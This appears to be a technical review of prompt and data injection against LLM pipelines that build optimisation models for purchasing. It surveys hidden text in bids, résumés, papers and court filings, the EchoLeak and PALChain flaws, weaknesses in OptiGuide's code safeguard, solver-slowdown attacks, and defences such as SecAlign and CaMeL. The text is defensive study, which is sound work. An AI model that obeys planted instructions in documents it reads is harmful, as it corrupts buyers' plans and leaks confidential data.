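A problem about tour packages shows that a formulation and its code can match and both be wrong. The aim was to minimise cost subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The language model left both quality requirements out of the formulation and the code, so the cheapest plan was to buy nothing. The formulation also lacked one of the capacity limits. Restoring that limit made the formulation match the code, but the cheapest plan was still to buy nothing. The cost rose to the correct 16,300 only when ORSMT checked both against the original requirements.

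Checking against the description is harder to automate because someone first has to turn the text into exact requirements. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model do the review, and the results depended greatly on the instructions. When asked for an overall judgement, it flagged 11 of 576 wrong answers. When asked to go through every constraint and quote the sentence behind it, it flagged 410 of them (71%), but also 373 of 876 correct answers (43%).

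In *VERAS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write both a program and the checks on its results. In one ORAgentBench task, an agent had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with a single robotic scope, which could be in only one operating room at a time. The agent overlooked this rule in both its program and its checks. The resulting schedule used the scope in two rooms at once, and it passed the agent's checks but failed the benchmark's.

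Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error. Their system, VERAS, tries to prevent it by checking the finished plan with programs called observers, which test it against constraints reconstructed from the task's text and data and record which kinds of rule they cover. A separate language model agent, the challenger, then looks for violations of the remaining rules. It starts with a fresh context, so it does not see the reasoning behind the original program. VERAS also rejects revisions that make the plan worse on the rules it can check.

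With GPT-5.4, VERAS passed 46 of the benchmark's 107 tasks, while OpenAI's Codex agent passed 38 using the same model. Most of the gain came from the 34 hard tasks, of which VERAS passed 12 and Codex passed 7. The comparison somewhat favours VERAS, because Ma and colleagues used results from this benchmark while developing VERAS and did not equalise the computing power the two systems used.

They also removed one component at a time on six hard tasks. The complete system had passed five of the six, and without the challenger it passed none. This suggests that a fresh reader is valuable, but six tasks is a very small sample. The complete system's score also came from its original run, while the other versions were run separately. It had passed only about a third of the hard tasks overall, so it might well have done worse on a second attempt at these six.

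The challenger starts with a fresh context but is not fully independent. It reads the same task files as the agent that wrote the program, and Ma and colleagues warn that it can still share the language model's biases. They also warn that a clean result from the observers covers only the rules the observers implement.

### Unfaithful models and altered descriptions

The tools above look for unfaithful models, which depart from their descriptions, as when a language model overlooks the defect limit. But a model can be faithful to a description that an attacker has altered to include something false. If a supplier's quote falsely gives the buyer's defect limit as 40 and no other document states the limit, a formulation with a limit of 40 is faithful, and the tools should pass it.

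Whether a tool can catch an attack therefore depends on the text it uses for comparison. The table is based on how the tools work, since no one appears to have tested them on these attacks. The middle column is for an auditor that receives all the text the pipeline used, and the last column is for one that receives only the buyer's specification.

| Planted text | Auditor with all the text | Auditor with only the specification |
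|---|---|---|
| Stored example without a quality limit | Can catch it, unless the example misleads the auditor too | Can catch it |
| Command in a quote to leave out the defect limit | Can catch it, unless the auditor also follows the command | Can catch it |
| False limit of 40 in a quote, when the specification says 25 | May notice the conflict | Can catch it |
| False claim in a quote that the buyer has waived the limit | Probably passes it | Can catch it |
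| False price for supplier C in an email | Passes it | Has no price to compare |
| False limit in the specification itself | Passes it | Passes it |

Instruction injection and poisoned examples usually produce a model that is unfaithful to the description, because the description still contains the buyer's real requirement. Data injection more often alters the description itself. The two cases overlap when a false number conflicts with a true one elsewhere in the text, and a careful auditor might then ask which is right.

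Comparing the formulation with the code, as ORSMT's main test does, catches fewer of these attacks. It would find a constraint that an automatic repair had deleted from the code, but it would normally miss a change that planted text had made to the formulation, because the code would contain the same change. VERAS has a similar weakness. Its observers reconstruct the rules from the task files, so a false waiver in those files could remove both a constraint and the check that enforces it. Falsification tests that take their expected values from a typed table of parameters would also accept a false number in that table.

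General knowledge can sometimes help detect an altered model. Opt-Verifier compares a model with the standard version of the problem, so it might flag a false statement that goods need not be conserved between warehouses. It has no such standard for a company's own rules, and a limit of 40 defects in an order of 1,000 is plausible.

Giving the auditor only the original specification protects against most false statements in quotes and emails, but it causes false alarms when the rules change. In the staffing example, such an auditor would flag the missing overtime limit in March even if the planner had waived it.

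## Field evidence on hidden text in supplier and counterparty documents

In a purchasing department, a modelling pipeline reads text written by companies that profit from its answer. A typical purchase has four steps:

1. The buyer sends out a request for quotations, which states the quantity, the quality requirements and the delivery terms.
2. Suppliers return bids with their prices, capacities and conditions.
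3. The buyer copies the numbers and conditions into a table.
4. A person or a solver compares the bids and decides how much to order from each supplier.

A solver is most useful when the buyer can split the order or when bids have conditions, such as a discount above 500 units. A language model could do the third step and write the formulation for the fourth. Bids often arrive as PDFs with cover letters and notes, so the language model may read much more than the price table.

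### Language models that read bids

Private companies seldom publish how they evaluate bids, so most of the public evidence comes from governments. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) reviewed the lists of AI uses that US civilian agencies published that year. More than 50 entries involved generative AI or similar tools in procurement or administration. They include an Energy Department tool for checking vendors' compliance and a health department tool that helps staff review proposals and draft technical evaluations.

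Federal rules require civilian agencies to say in the solicitation if AI output will be a principal basis for choosing a contractor. Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, found only a handful of solicitations with such a warning. All came from the Defense Department, which is exempt from the rules.

None of these tools is known to write a linear program. US evaluators generally rate proposals and weigh the ratings against price, so planted text would influence a written judgement rather than a constraint in a model.

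A losing bidder still has some legal protection, because evaluators must use their own judgement and document it. According to National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026), a bidder may have grounds for a protest if an AI summary omitted part of its proposal or applied criteria that the solicitation never mentioned. Planted text in a rival's bid could cause either error, but the losing bidder would have to prove it. In a protest decided in January 2026, a company alleged that an agency had relied on generative AI instead of its evaluators, then dropped the argument for lack of evidence. Timm knew of no protest that had produced a ruling on this question.

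The buyer's own staff can also misuse a language model. The Bid Lab's *AI Bid Rigging* describes an employee in Bellingham who used one to write very specific requirements that favoured his preferred vendor, which then won a $2.7 million contract. No supplier had planted any text in this case.

### The limits of a supplier's authority

A supplier may promote its product and set its own price, which it must honour if the buyer accepts. In one case Timm describes, a US agency chose an offer that cost 15% more, partly because the bidder promised to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The office that hears bid protests accepted this reasoning.

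A supplier may also add a constraint. Suppose supplier C states that it accepts no order below 200 units. The buyer cannot meet its defect limit without C, so the cheapest plan becomes 350 units from A, 450 from B and 200 from C. The condition is honest, but it doubles C's order and raises the total cost from 11,000 to 11,250. A pipeline that ignored every constraint in a bid would produce plans that suppliers would refuse to carry out.

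But no supplier has authority over a rival's price, the buyer's defect limit or the buyer's cap of 600 units per supplier. Each would want a different change to those numbers:

| Supplier | False number | Its order | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defect limit of 32 instead of 25 | 300 → 600 | 10,400 |
| B | Cap on B of 750 instead of 600 | 600 → 750 | 10,750 |
| C | Defect limit of 14 instead of 25 | 100 → 600 | 12,800 |

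A and C want to move the same limit in opposite directions. If both planted false limits, the conflict might expose them. The change C wants is also the most expensive for the buyer.

C can honestly raise its order to 500 units by cutting its price from 14 to just under 11.50. A would have to cut its price from 10 to below 5 to sell more, and its revenue would fall. B already sells as much as the buyer allows, so a price cut cannot help it. A supplier in A's or B's position therefore has a stronger motive to tamper with the buyer's rules than one in C's position, at least if it cannot improve its quality or negotiate a higher cap.

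Two false numbers can also cancel out each other's effect on the reported cost. If B removed its cap and lowered the defect limit to 20, it would win the entire order of 1,000 units, and the reported cost would be 11,000, the same as for the correct plan.

A field-level permission that limits each bid to the supplier's own entries would block all of these changes, but it would not stop a supplier from lying about its own defect rate.

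### Hidden text in résumés

The largest field study of planted text concerns job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

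Their detector first used a program to search for text that a person could not easily see, such as tiny type or white letters on a white background. It then used GPT-5 to classify each hidden passage as an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident.

The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second. Zhang and colleagues manually checked a sample and estimated that 86.1% of flags were correct. If that holds for both sets, about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%, contained planted text. They call their estimate of prevalence a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. They found no planted text in 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, but a sample of that size cannot rule out planted text in up to 3.6% of such résumés, several times the rate detected.

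In the first set, 90.5% of the flagged résumés contained no command, and in the second, 95.7%. Most of these résumés hid lists of skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. Their category is broader than planting false facts, because they did not check whether the applicants had the skills they listed, and some of the hidden text may have been true.

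Ordinary filters were poor at distinguishing résumés with hidden text from those without it. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, two detectors designed to recognise planted commands found only 5 and 7 of the 100. A third found 87 but also flagged almost every résumé without hidden text.

Hiding text in résumés predates language models. Between 2019 and 2023, 0.6–0.8% of the résumés from tracking systems contained hidden text, presumably to fool keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The number could rise while the rate fell because hireEZ was processing many more résumés by the end of that period.

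Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) tested whether inserted text could raise résumé scores at the job site Indeed. Their system scored each résumé from 0 to 4 on each of the employer's criteria, much as a pipeline turns a bid into a row of numbers. They inserted ten passages containing commands or pleas for high scores, and counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of zeros.

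OpenAI's o4-mini resisted all ten passages without extra protection. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini resisted them all only with both explicit warnings and a suitable way of presenting the résumé, so requiring the answer in a fixed format was evidently not enough. The passages did not include a plain list of false skills, which is what applicants most often hide.

### From résumés to bids

The résumé study shows that some people plant text in a document when they expect software to read it and have something to gain. It also suggests that a buyer who searched bids only for commands would miss most of the planted text. Neither finding establishes how often bids contain planted text.

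Tampering should be less common in supplier documents than in résumés, because a supplier has a reputation, a contract and often a long relationship to protect, while a job applicant usually sends out many applications and may never hear from the employer again. But a single order can be worth far more than a job application, and a supplier that bids every month has many chances to learn what works.

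Applicants also use hidden text for a different purpose, mostly to add claims about themselves, as a supplier might overstate its own quality. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any applicants who tried to change a rival's qualifications or the employer's requirements, which would be like supplier A altering the defect limit.

Finally, the detector looked only for text that people could not see, so it would miss a false sentence about the buyer's quality policy in ordinary type on page 6 of a quote. If anyone questioned the sentence, the supplier could call it a misunderstanding.

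Competition may weaken hidden text less among suppliers than among job applicants. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden text became less useful as more applicants used it, because they were all trying to move up the same ranking. Suppliers can gain from different parts of a formulation, so their changes would not always cancel out. For example, a false cap for supplier B and a false defect limit from supplier A could both take effect.

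### Journals, courts and companies

Several documented cases involve commands hidden in papers, legal filings and web pages:

| Case | Date | Intended reader | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic preprints | July 2025 | AI used by peer reviewers | Journalists searched public papers | Some authors withdrew or replaced their papers |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | February 2026 | AI assistants with memory | Microsoft examined links in email traffic | Microsoft identified 31 companies |
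| Labour claim in Brazil | May 2026 | AI used by the defendant or the court | The court noticed oddities in the document | Fine of about R$84,250 |
| Lawsuit in Connecticut | July and August 2026 | AI used by the court | Court staff noticed extra white space | Sanction and loss of electronic filing |

Hidden prompts appeared first in preprints. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a report that found them in 17 papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions. The journal *Nature* independently found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026). Most of the prompts asked for a positive review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that one author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the practice as a test of whether reviewers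 were breaking the rules by using AI.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that hidden prompts have since turned up in published papers too. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes a biomechanics article that Taylor & Francis retracted after its five authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer. The text had stayed in the article throughout the journal's publication process.

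The Brazilian case is closer to purchasing, because the hidden text was partly aimed at the other side's software. Two lawyers filed a labour claim worth about R$842,500 in the state of Pará. The filing contained an instruction in white type for any AI that read it to contest the claim only superficially and not challenge its documents. The defendant's lawyer is the one who contests a claim, and has to read the claimant's document much as a buyer has to read a supplier's bid.

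Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, explains that the command had no effect because the defendant never responded. The court still fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim on 12 May 2026, holding that the attempt itself was the offence. Sagin writes that the court found the hidden text through its own reading, while Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credits the court's AI tools. e15's *Skrytý text v životopisu či u soudu* reports that Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça found several more filings with hidden prompts in the spring.

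Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a surgery group, hid instructions in three-point white type in a motion he filed on 24 July 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the judge warned him about concealed text a week later and sanctioned him on 6 August. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the court does not use AI to read filings. Like Elliott, most suppliers would not know what system would read their documents.

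Companies also hide instructions to AI assistants for commercial gain. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft's security researchers examined 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Each was attached to a button that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's AI assistant with a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A buyer who clicked such a button while researching suppliers might later get biased suggestions about which ones to invite to bid. That could change the list of bidders before anyone wrote the optimisation model, but Search Engine Journal does not report whether any purchase changed.

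The company named on a document may not know about the hidden text. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes finding transparent text on two pages of a report by the company RWA.io, with instructions on how an AI should summarise the report. He writes that the company was as surprised as he was. A buyer who found similar text in a quote would have to consider whether the supplier, a contractor or an earlier author of the template had put it there.

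### EchoLeak

A supplier may be able to get text in front of a buyer's language model without submitting a bid. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email could make Copilot send internal information to the attacker through a web address.

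Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak stole information and did not change any numbers, but an attack on a formulation would start the same way. If an employee asked an AI assistant to collect the requirements for a purchase, it might retrieve a supplier's email together with the buyer's specification.

Other assistants have had similar weaknesses. According to Search Engine Journal, researchers showed in August 2025 that text in calendar invitations, emails and document titles could make Google's Gemini delete appointments or operate household devices. Google had added safeguards before the researchers published their findings.

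### No confirmed case in procurement

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which planted text changed a purchasing award or a freight contract. The closest reports are about payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises two campaigns documented by Zscaler, a security company, in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments. The summary is AI-generated, and neither campaign involved a buyer comparing bids. A case in staff scheduling would be even harder to find, since rosters are internal documents that seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

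One explanation is that such attacks are rare. There may still be few companies that let a language model write the optimization model that decides who wins a contract, and a supplier usually cannot tell which ones do. A supplier caught planting text could lose the customer and face legal action. Many buyers also collect prices through forms with fixed fields, which leave little room for a planted sentence.

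The other explanation is that nobody has a reason to look for hidden text. Anyone can search preprints, and the Connecticut filings were public, but usually only the buyer and the bidder see a bid. Supplier B would not know that supplier A's quote contained a false defect limit. The buyer would see a valid, cheap plan. After discovering too many defective parts, it might well blame the supplier's quality or an ordinary modelling error.

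Brazil's National Council of Justice warned courts in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that a summary can look impartial even after hidden text has influenced it, and that human review can become a formality when staff handle many documents and cannot trace the sources.

The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If each successful attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there would be a 90% chance that none of 100 successful attacks had been reported. The lack of reports isn't evidence that attacks are common, either. For now, the small number of suitable pipelines seems the more likely explanation for it, but this explanation will become less convincing as more companies automate their purchasing.

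Buyers could gather more evidence by scanning old bids for hidden text. At the résumé detector's rate of 1.35 seconds and about $0.0001 per file, scanning 10,000 bids would take less than four hours and cost about a dollar. To find false statements in visible text, buyers would also have to check past awards against their own records.

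## Vulnerability reports on running solver scripts written by language models

In many pipelines, the language model writes a Python program that builds the formulation and calls the solver. Because Python is a general-purpose language, the program can also read files, use stored passwords and send data over the internet, if the account running it has permission. Injected text that influences the program may affect the computer as well as the plan the solver produces.

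Suppose supplier A's quote leads the language model to add a few lines of code that send the other quotes to an outside address. The plan could still be correct, but A would learn its rivals' prices and could use them to choose the most profitable false number for a later quote.

Programs written by language models can also do damage without an attacker. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, and found that 170 led to data loss and 101 to security breaches. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying existing code, but it changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. The reports cannot show how often such failures happen, and coding agents usually have wider permissions than a program that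 solves a purchasing problem needs.

### Programs and model files

Declarative model files, such as the LP files that EvoOpt-LLM edits, state the variables, constraints and objective but contain no commands. Planted text can still remove the defect limit from such a file, but the file cannot make the solver open the buyer's email unless an attacker finds a bug in the software that reads the file.

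Modelling languages can do more than describe a model. AMPL also has a command language that can read and write files and start other programs. MiniZinc is closer to a pure modelling format, though a model can include other files. A pipeline that relies on a declarative format for safety should therefore reject AMPL's commands and control which files a model may include.

### OptiGuide

OptiGuide, a system from Microsoft, uses Python but asks the language model for only a small part of the program. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, designed it for planners who want to understand or question a solver's plan. Engineers write the full optimisation program in advance. One of the paper's examples, about a coffee company, works as follows:

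1. A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.
2. OptiGuide puts the question in a prompt with example questions, their answers in code, and descriptions of functions that the engineers have written.
3. The language model writes a snippet of code, in this case a constraint that sets the shipment to zero.
4. A component called the safeguard checks the snippet.
5. OptiGuide inserts the snippet into the program and solves the problem again.
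6. The language model reads the results and explains how the new plan and its cost differ from the original.

The program has one place for snippets that change data, such as demand, and another for snippets that add constraints. Neither restricts what a snippet can do. Gurobi's Python library, which the program uses, also has commands that remove constraints and change the objective.

Li and colleagues point out that a snippet could also stop the shipment by raising its cost to 10 billion per unit. A reviewer who looked only for new constraints would miss this change.

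Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five problems, including coffee distribution, facility location and staff assignment. They grouped the questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30 variations on one question, and the language model passed a set only if it answered every question in it correctly. GPT-4 passed 59% of the sets with no examples in the prompt. With ten randomly chosen examples, it passed 93% when the examples came from the same set as the test question and 84% when they came from other sets. Some of the wrong code snippets ran without an error, and Li and colleagues list these undetected mistakes among the system's limitations.

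Microsoft then used OptiGuide in planning server deliveries to its Azure data centres. The integer program chooses a supplier, a delivery date and a location for each request, and Gurobi solves it every hour with about 500 MB of input data. In early tests with GPT-4, accuracy exceeded 90% on the kinds of question that the examples covered. In April 2026, INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, gave the planning system its Edelman Award. According to the announcement (INFORMS, 2026), Microsoft still has an assistant based on OptiGuide, and the assistant has reduced the team's workload by 23%.

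The planners are employees, so their questions are unlikely to contain planted text. However, OptiGuide can consult documents when a question needs background knowledge, and a supplier could have written one of them. A corrupted snippet would not directly change the hourly plan, which the solver computes separately. But planners can override that plan, and a wrong answer might persuade them to.

Li and colleagues designed OptiGuide to keep the company's input data in the solver or database and out of the prompt. This limits what the language model's provider sees, but the code the model writes runs on a machine that holds the data.

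### What the safeguard catches

Li and colleagues describe the safeguard mainly as quality control. It checks whether the code is valid and starts a repair if something fails. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a library for building multi-agent systems, describes a version of OptiGuide in which a separate agent checks the code for safety before it runs.

The documentation for AG2, a library that grew out of AutoGen, contains a public version of this design that reuses OptiGuide's prompts. Under the safeguard prompt, the language model must answer in one word whether the code is safe to run, and unsafe code is defined as malicious code that would break security or privacy. "Safe" would be the right answer for a snippet that deleted the buyer's defect limit, because the deletion exposes no data and does not harm the computer.

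*AutoGen* also reports a test on 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe. Using separate agents to write and check the code, instead of one agent for both, raised the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that a separate checker helps, but the test did not cover code that is safe to run but models the problem incorrectly. Both language models are also several generations old.

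The AG2 example has other weaknesses as a security check. It runs the snippet unless the safeguard's reply contains the word for danger, so an empty reply counts as approval. When the safeguard blocks a snippet, the writing agent may try again up to three times. If planted text made every attempt unsafe and the safeguard caught each one with an independent 90% probability, at least one of the four attempts would pass about 34% of the time. The example is a tutorial, and Microsoft's production system may well have stronger checks. According to the project's code page, Microsoft's *OptiGuide* has safeguards, but adversarial vulnerabilities can still arise.

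### Vulnerability records for PALChain

Security researchers identify publicly known flaws by CVE numbers and often rate their severity from 0 to 10 using the CVSS system. Several CVE records from 2023 concern PALChain, a component of LangChain, which is a popular library for building applications with language models. PALChain answered a question by having a language model write a Python program and then running it.

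Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* explains that PALChain ran code written by a language model with Python's built-in exec function, without properly checking it first. An attacker who could influence the model's input could therefore make PALChain run code of their choice. Wiz gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, citing the US National Vulnerability Database.

The score is high because an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by another user, and could seriously affect the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.236)* (2023) gives these details and recommends version 0.0.236 or later. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-36258 langchain* (2023) instead lists every version before 0.0.247 as vulnerable, so a company still using an older version would be safer upgrading to 0.0.247 or later.

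INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) describes the same kind of flaw in an earlier version of PALChain, also rated 9.8 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) lists two affected functions, one of which handles mathematical problems. PALChain is therefore quite similar to a modelling pipeline, which also turns a written problem into a program and runs it.

A later record, CVE-2024-5565, concerns Vanna.AI, a library that answers questions about databases. The library had a language model write Python code to draw charts, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run other code instead.

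The records show that this design can be dangerous, but not how often attackers have used it. A pipeline that accepts questions only from employees would be harder for attackers to reach than the severity score implies. But if it also reads suppliers' quotes, an outsider can influence its input without an account, as an email sender could with EchoLeak.

### Valid models that take too long to solve

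A script can also use too much computing time. In *CloakFEM*, Zheng (2026) studied this risk in finite element solvers, which engineers use to predict things like how a part will bend under a load. These solvers divide the part into small pieces and solve equations that connect them, often by improving an approximate answer over many iterations.

Zheng had language models modify 1,068 engineering problems to make them slower to solve. The models could change materials, loads and shapes, but not the solver's settings. They received the result of each attempt and could run the solver up to 40 times per problem. An attempt counted only if the input was valid and the solver finished.

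In the most extreme case, the number of iterations rose from 43 to 247,367. Among the 685 problems that Zheng measured by iterations, the version that used a GPT model achieved a median increase of 2.6 times, and the increase was about 127 times or more for 10% of problems. In a separate test on 444 problems, where each number had to stay between half and twice its original value, the median increase was 4%, but a quarter of the problems still needed over 1.5 times as many iterations.

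Limiting the number of iterations was an imperfect defence because some legitimate problems are also slow to solve. In one comparison, a limit that rejected 1% of legitimate problems caught only 34.5% of the attacks. Changing the solution method could reduce the slowdown, but no method that Zheng tested on a range of problems combined a small slowdown, little computation on legitimate inputs and reliable completion.

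Integer programs can also become much harder after a small change. Suppose a company has 101 pallets, each holding 2 units, and must ship exactly 100 units. Let x_i equal 1 if pallet i ships and 0 if it does not:

    2 (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_101) = 100

Any 50 pallets meet the requirement, so the solver finds a plan at once. If planted text changes 100 to 101, no plan exists, because the pallets can only supply an even number of units. A solver that worked only by splitting the problem into cases would have to examine at least 2^50 of them, more than a quadrillion, to discover this. Even after it had decided whether to ship each of any 50 pallets, fractions of the remaining ones could still make up the total.

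Modern solvers detect that the left side is always even and stop immediately, but not every difficult model has such a shortcut. A long run is also weak evidence of tampering, since Gurobi often ran out of time in *FrontierOR* when no attacker was involved.

Zheng did not test integer programs or attack a real service. A supplier would also lack the feedback from repeated runs and would usually gain little from slowing the buyer's computer. A supplier that already had most of the buyer's business might benefit, though, if the buyer repeated last month's orders whenever the solver missed a deadline.

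### Isolating the script

Developers can limit what a script can reach and how much computing power it can use:

| Measure | What it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Access to other files and passwords | The script misuses the data it receives |
| Import limits | Access to unnecessary software libraries | The script misuses a permitted library |
| Time and memory limits | Endless loops and excessive memory use | The solver stops with a poor plan or none |
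| Network blocking | Sending data to outsiders | The script puts confidential data in its results |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says AutoGen can run code in a Docker container or a local process, and calls both sandboxed. However, an ordinary local process can usually read whatever its user can read, while code in a container can normally read only the container's files and those the operator shares with it. A virtual machine separates the script further because it runs its own operating system. With a container or a virtual machine, the operator should share only the current problem's data and delete the environment after the run.

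Import limits are weaker on their own. A purchasing script needs a solver library, and such libraries can often read and write model files. Python programs can also load other code indirectly, so a list of forbidden names is easy to get around.

Time limits work best when a separate program enforces them, because it can end the whole process regardless of what the script is doing. The AG2 example sets a 60-second limit with the eventlet library, but runs the snippet in the same process as the rest of the program. Eventlet normally interrupts code only when the code pauses, for example to wait for a network reply, so it may not stop a long calculation. The solver's own time limit is also useful, but a script that controls the solver can change it.

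Blocking the network would stop supplier A from receiving its rivals' quotes directly. If a commercial solver needs to contact a licence server, the operator can allow only that connection. The script's printed results also need checking if a language model will read them, because they could contain more planted instructions.

### Protecting the computer and protecting the plan

A fully isolated script can still return a corrupted plan. Suppose the pipeline runs the purchasing script in a new virtual machine with no network connection, and the script reads only the data for this order and finishes in less than a second. The run violates no security rule, but if the formulation lacks the defect limit, the buyer still receives the plan with 32 expected defects.

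Checking the plan does not protect the computer, because a script could return the correct plan after copying the other suppliers' quotes to an outside address. The buyer needs to run the script in isolation to prevent the copying, and needs an independent copy of its requirements to find the limit missing from the model.

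## Designs that keep untrusted text away from model parameters

Developers can protect the formulation as well as the computer by training the language model to ignore planted instructions, restricting what outside text can change, or testing the finished optimization model. Each method leaves different gaps, so a company may want to combine them.

### Training the language model

Training requires few changes to the rest of the pipeline and adds no computation when the model runs. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, built their training examples automatically by adding an unrelated instruction to the data that accompanied an ordinary request. Each example has a good answer, which responds to the request, and a bad answer, which responds to the planted instruction. Training minimises this quantity:

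    −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, y_w is the good answer and y_l is the bad one. The model in training gives an answer with probability π, and the original model gives it with probability π_ref. β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the good answer becomes more likely, relative to the bad one, than it was under the original model.

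In the 2024 tests, attacks written by hand never succeeded against SecAlign. Attacks optimised by a computer with full access to the model mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Members of the same team later found that this protection could make agents much less able to complete their tasks. SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) showed that models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that may be the user's own request. The paper tested a large Llama model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel while reading planted text. Training with the planted instruction always at the end reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 59.8% to 15.5%. No attack succeeded, but an agent that often does nothing will also carry out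 few planted instructions.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and uses the original model's answers as training examples. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the model completed 84.5% of the tasks. The aim was only to preserve the model's performance, so it is unclear why it completed so many more tasks than before. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuned models generally remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their text to the defence.

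Data injection is a more basic problem for a modelling pipeline. The training teaches a model to ignore commands in the data but still use the data, so the model may use a false defect limit of 40. The method also relies on the developer to label untrusted text. If the buyer pastes a supplier's quote into the problem description, the quote has the same authority as the buyer's own text.

### Restricting what outside text can change

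Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that an attacker may fool the language model. Once a model has read untrusted text, they argue, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this, which a purchasing pipeline could use as follows:

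| Pattern | Use in purchasing | What a planted sentence in a quote can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The language model picks an approved model and never reads the quotes | Nothing, but another program must read the quotes |
| Plan, then execute | The language model fixes its steps before it reads the quotes | Any number it takes from the quotes |
| Map-reduce | A separate language model reads each quote and returns only numbers | The numbers from that quote |
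| Dual language model | One model works with symbols, and another reads the quotes but has no tools | The values behind the symbols |
| Code, then execute | The language model writes the whole program before anyone opens a quote | The values that the program reads |
| Context minimisation | The pipeline removes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose | Steps that come before the removal |

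OptiMUS's separation of symbols from values resembles the dual design, but the same language model reads the full description and writes the constraints.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL limits the influence of untrusted data by working out from the user's trusted request which steps to take and how data may move between them. In purchasing, its program might read a price from each quote, put it in the matching field and call the solver. A sentence in supplier A's quote could give a false price for A, but it could not add a step that deletes the defect limit.

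Fides, another system, labels data by how far the agent can trust it. Wang and colleagues explain that such labels can prevent untrusted data from triggering privileged actions. A pipeline could similarly keep every number from a quote out of the fields that belong to the buyer.

This kind of protection has a much stronger basis than training, because ordinary software enforces it even when the language model makes a mistake. But it depends on someone writing the right restrictions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* notes that the guarantees hold only for the data flows and policies specified in advance. If a language model wrote the purchasing template after reading the suppliers' quotes, planted text could corrupt the template, and the software would enforce the wrong rules.

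### AgentVisor

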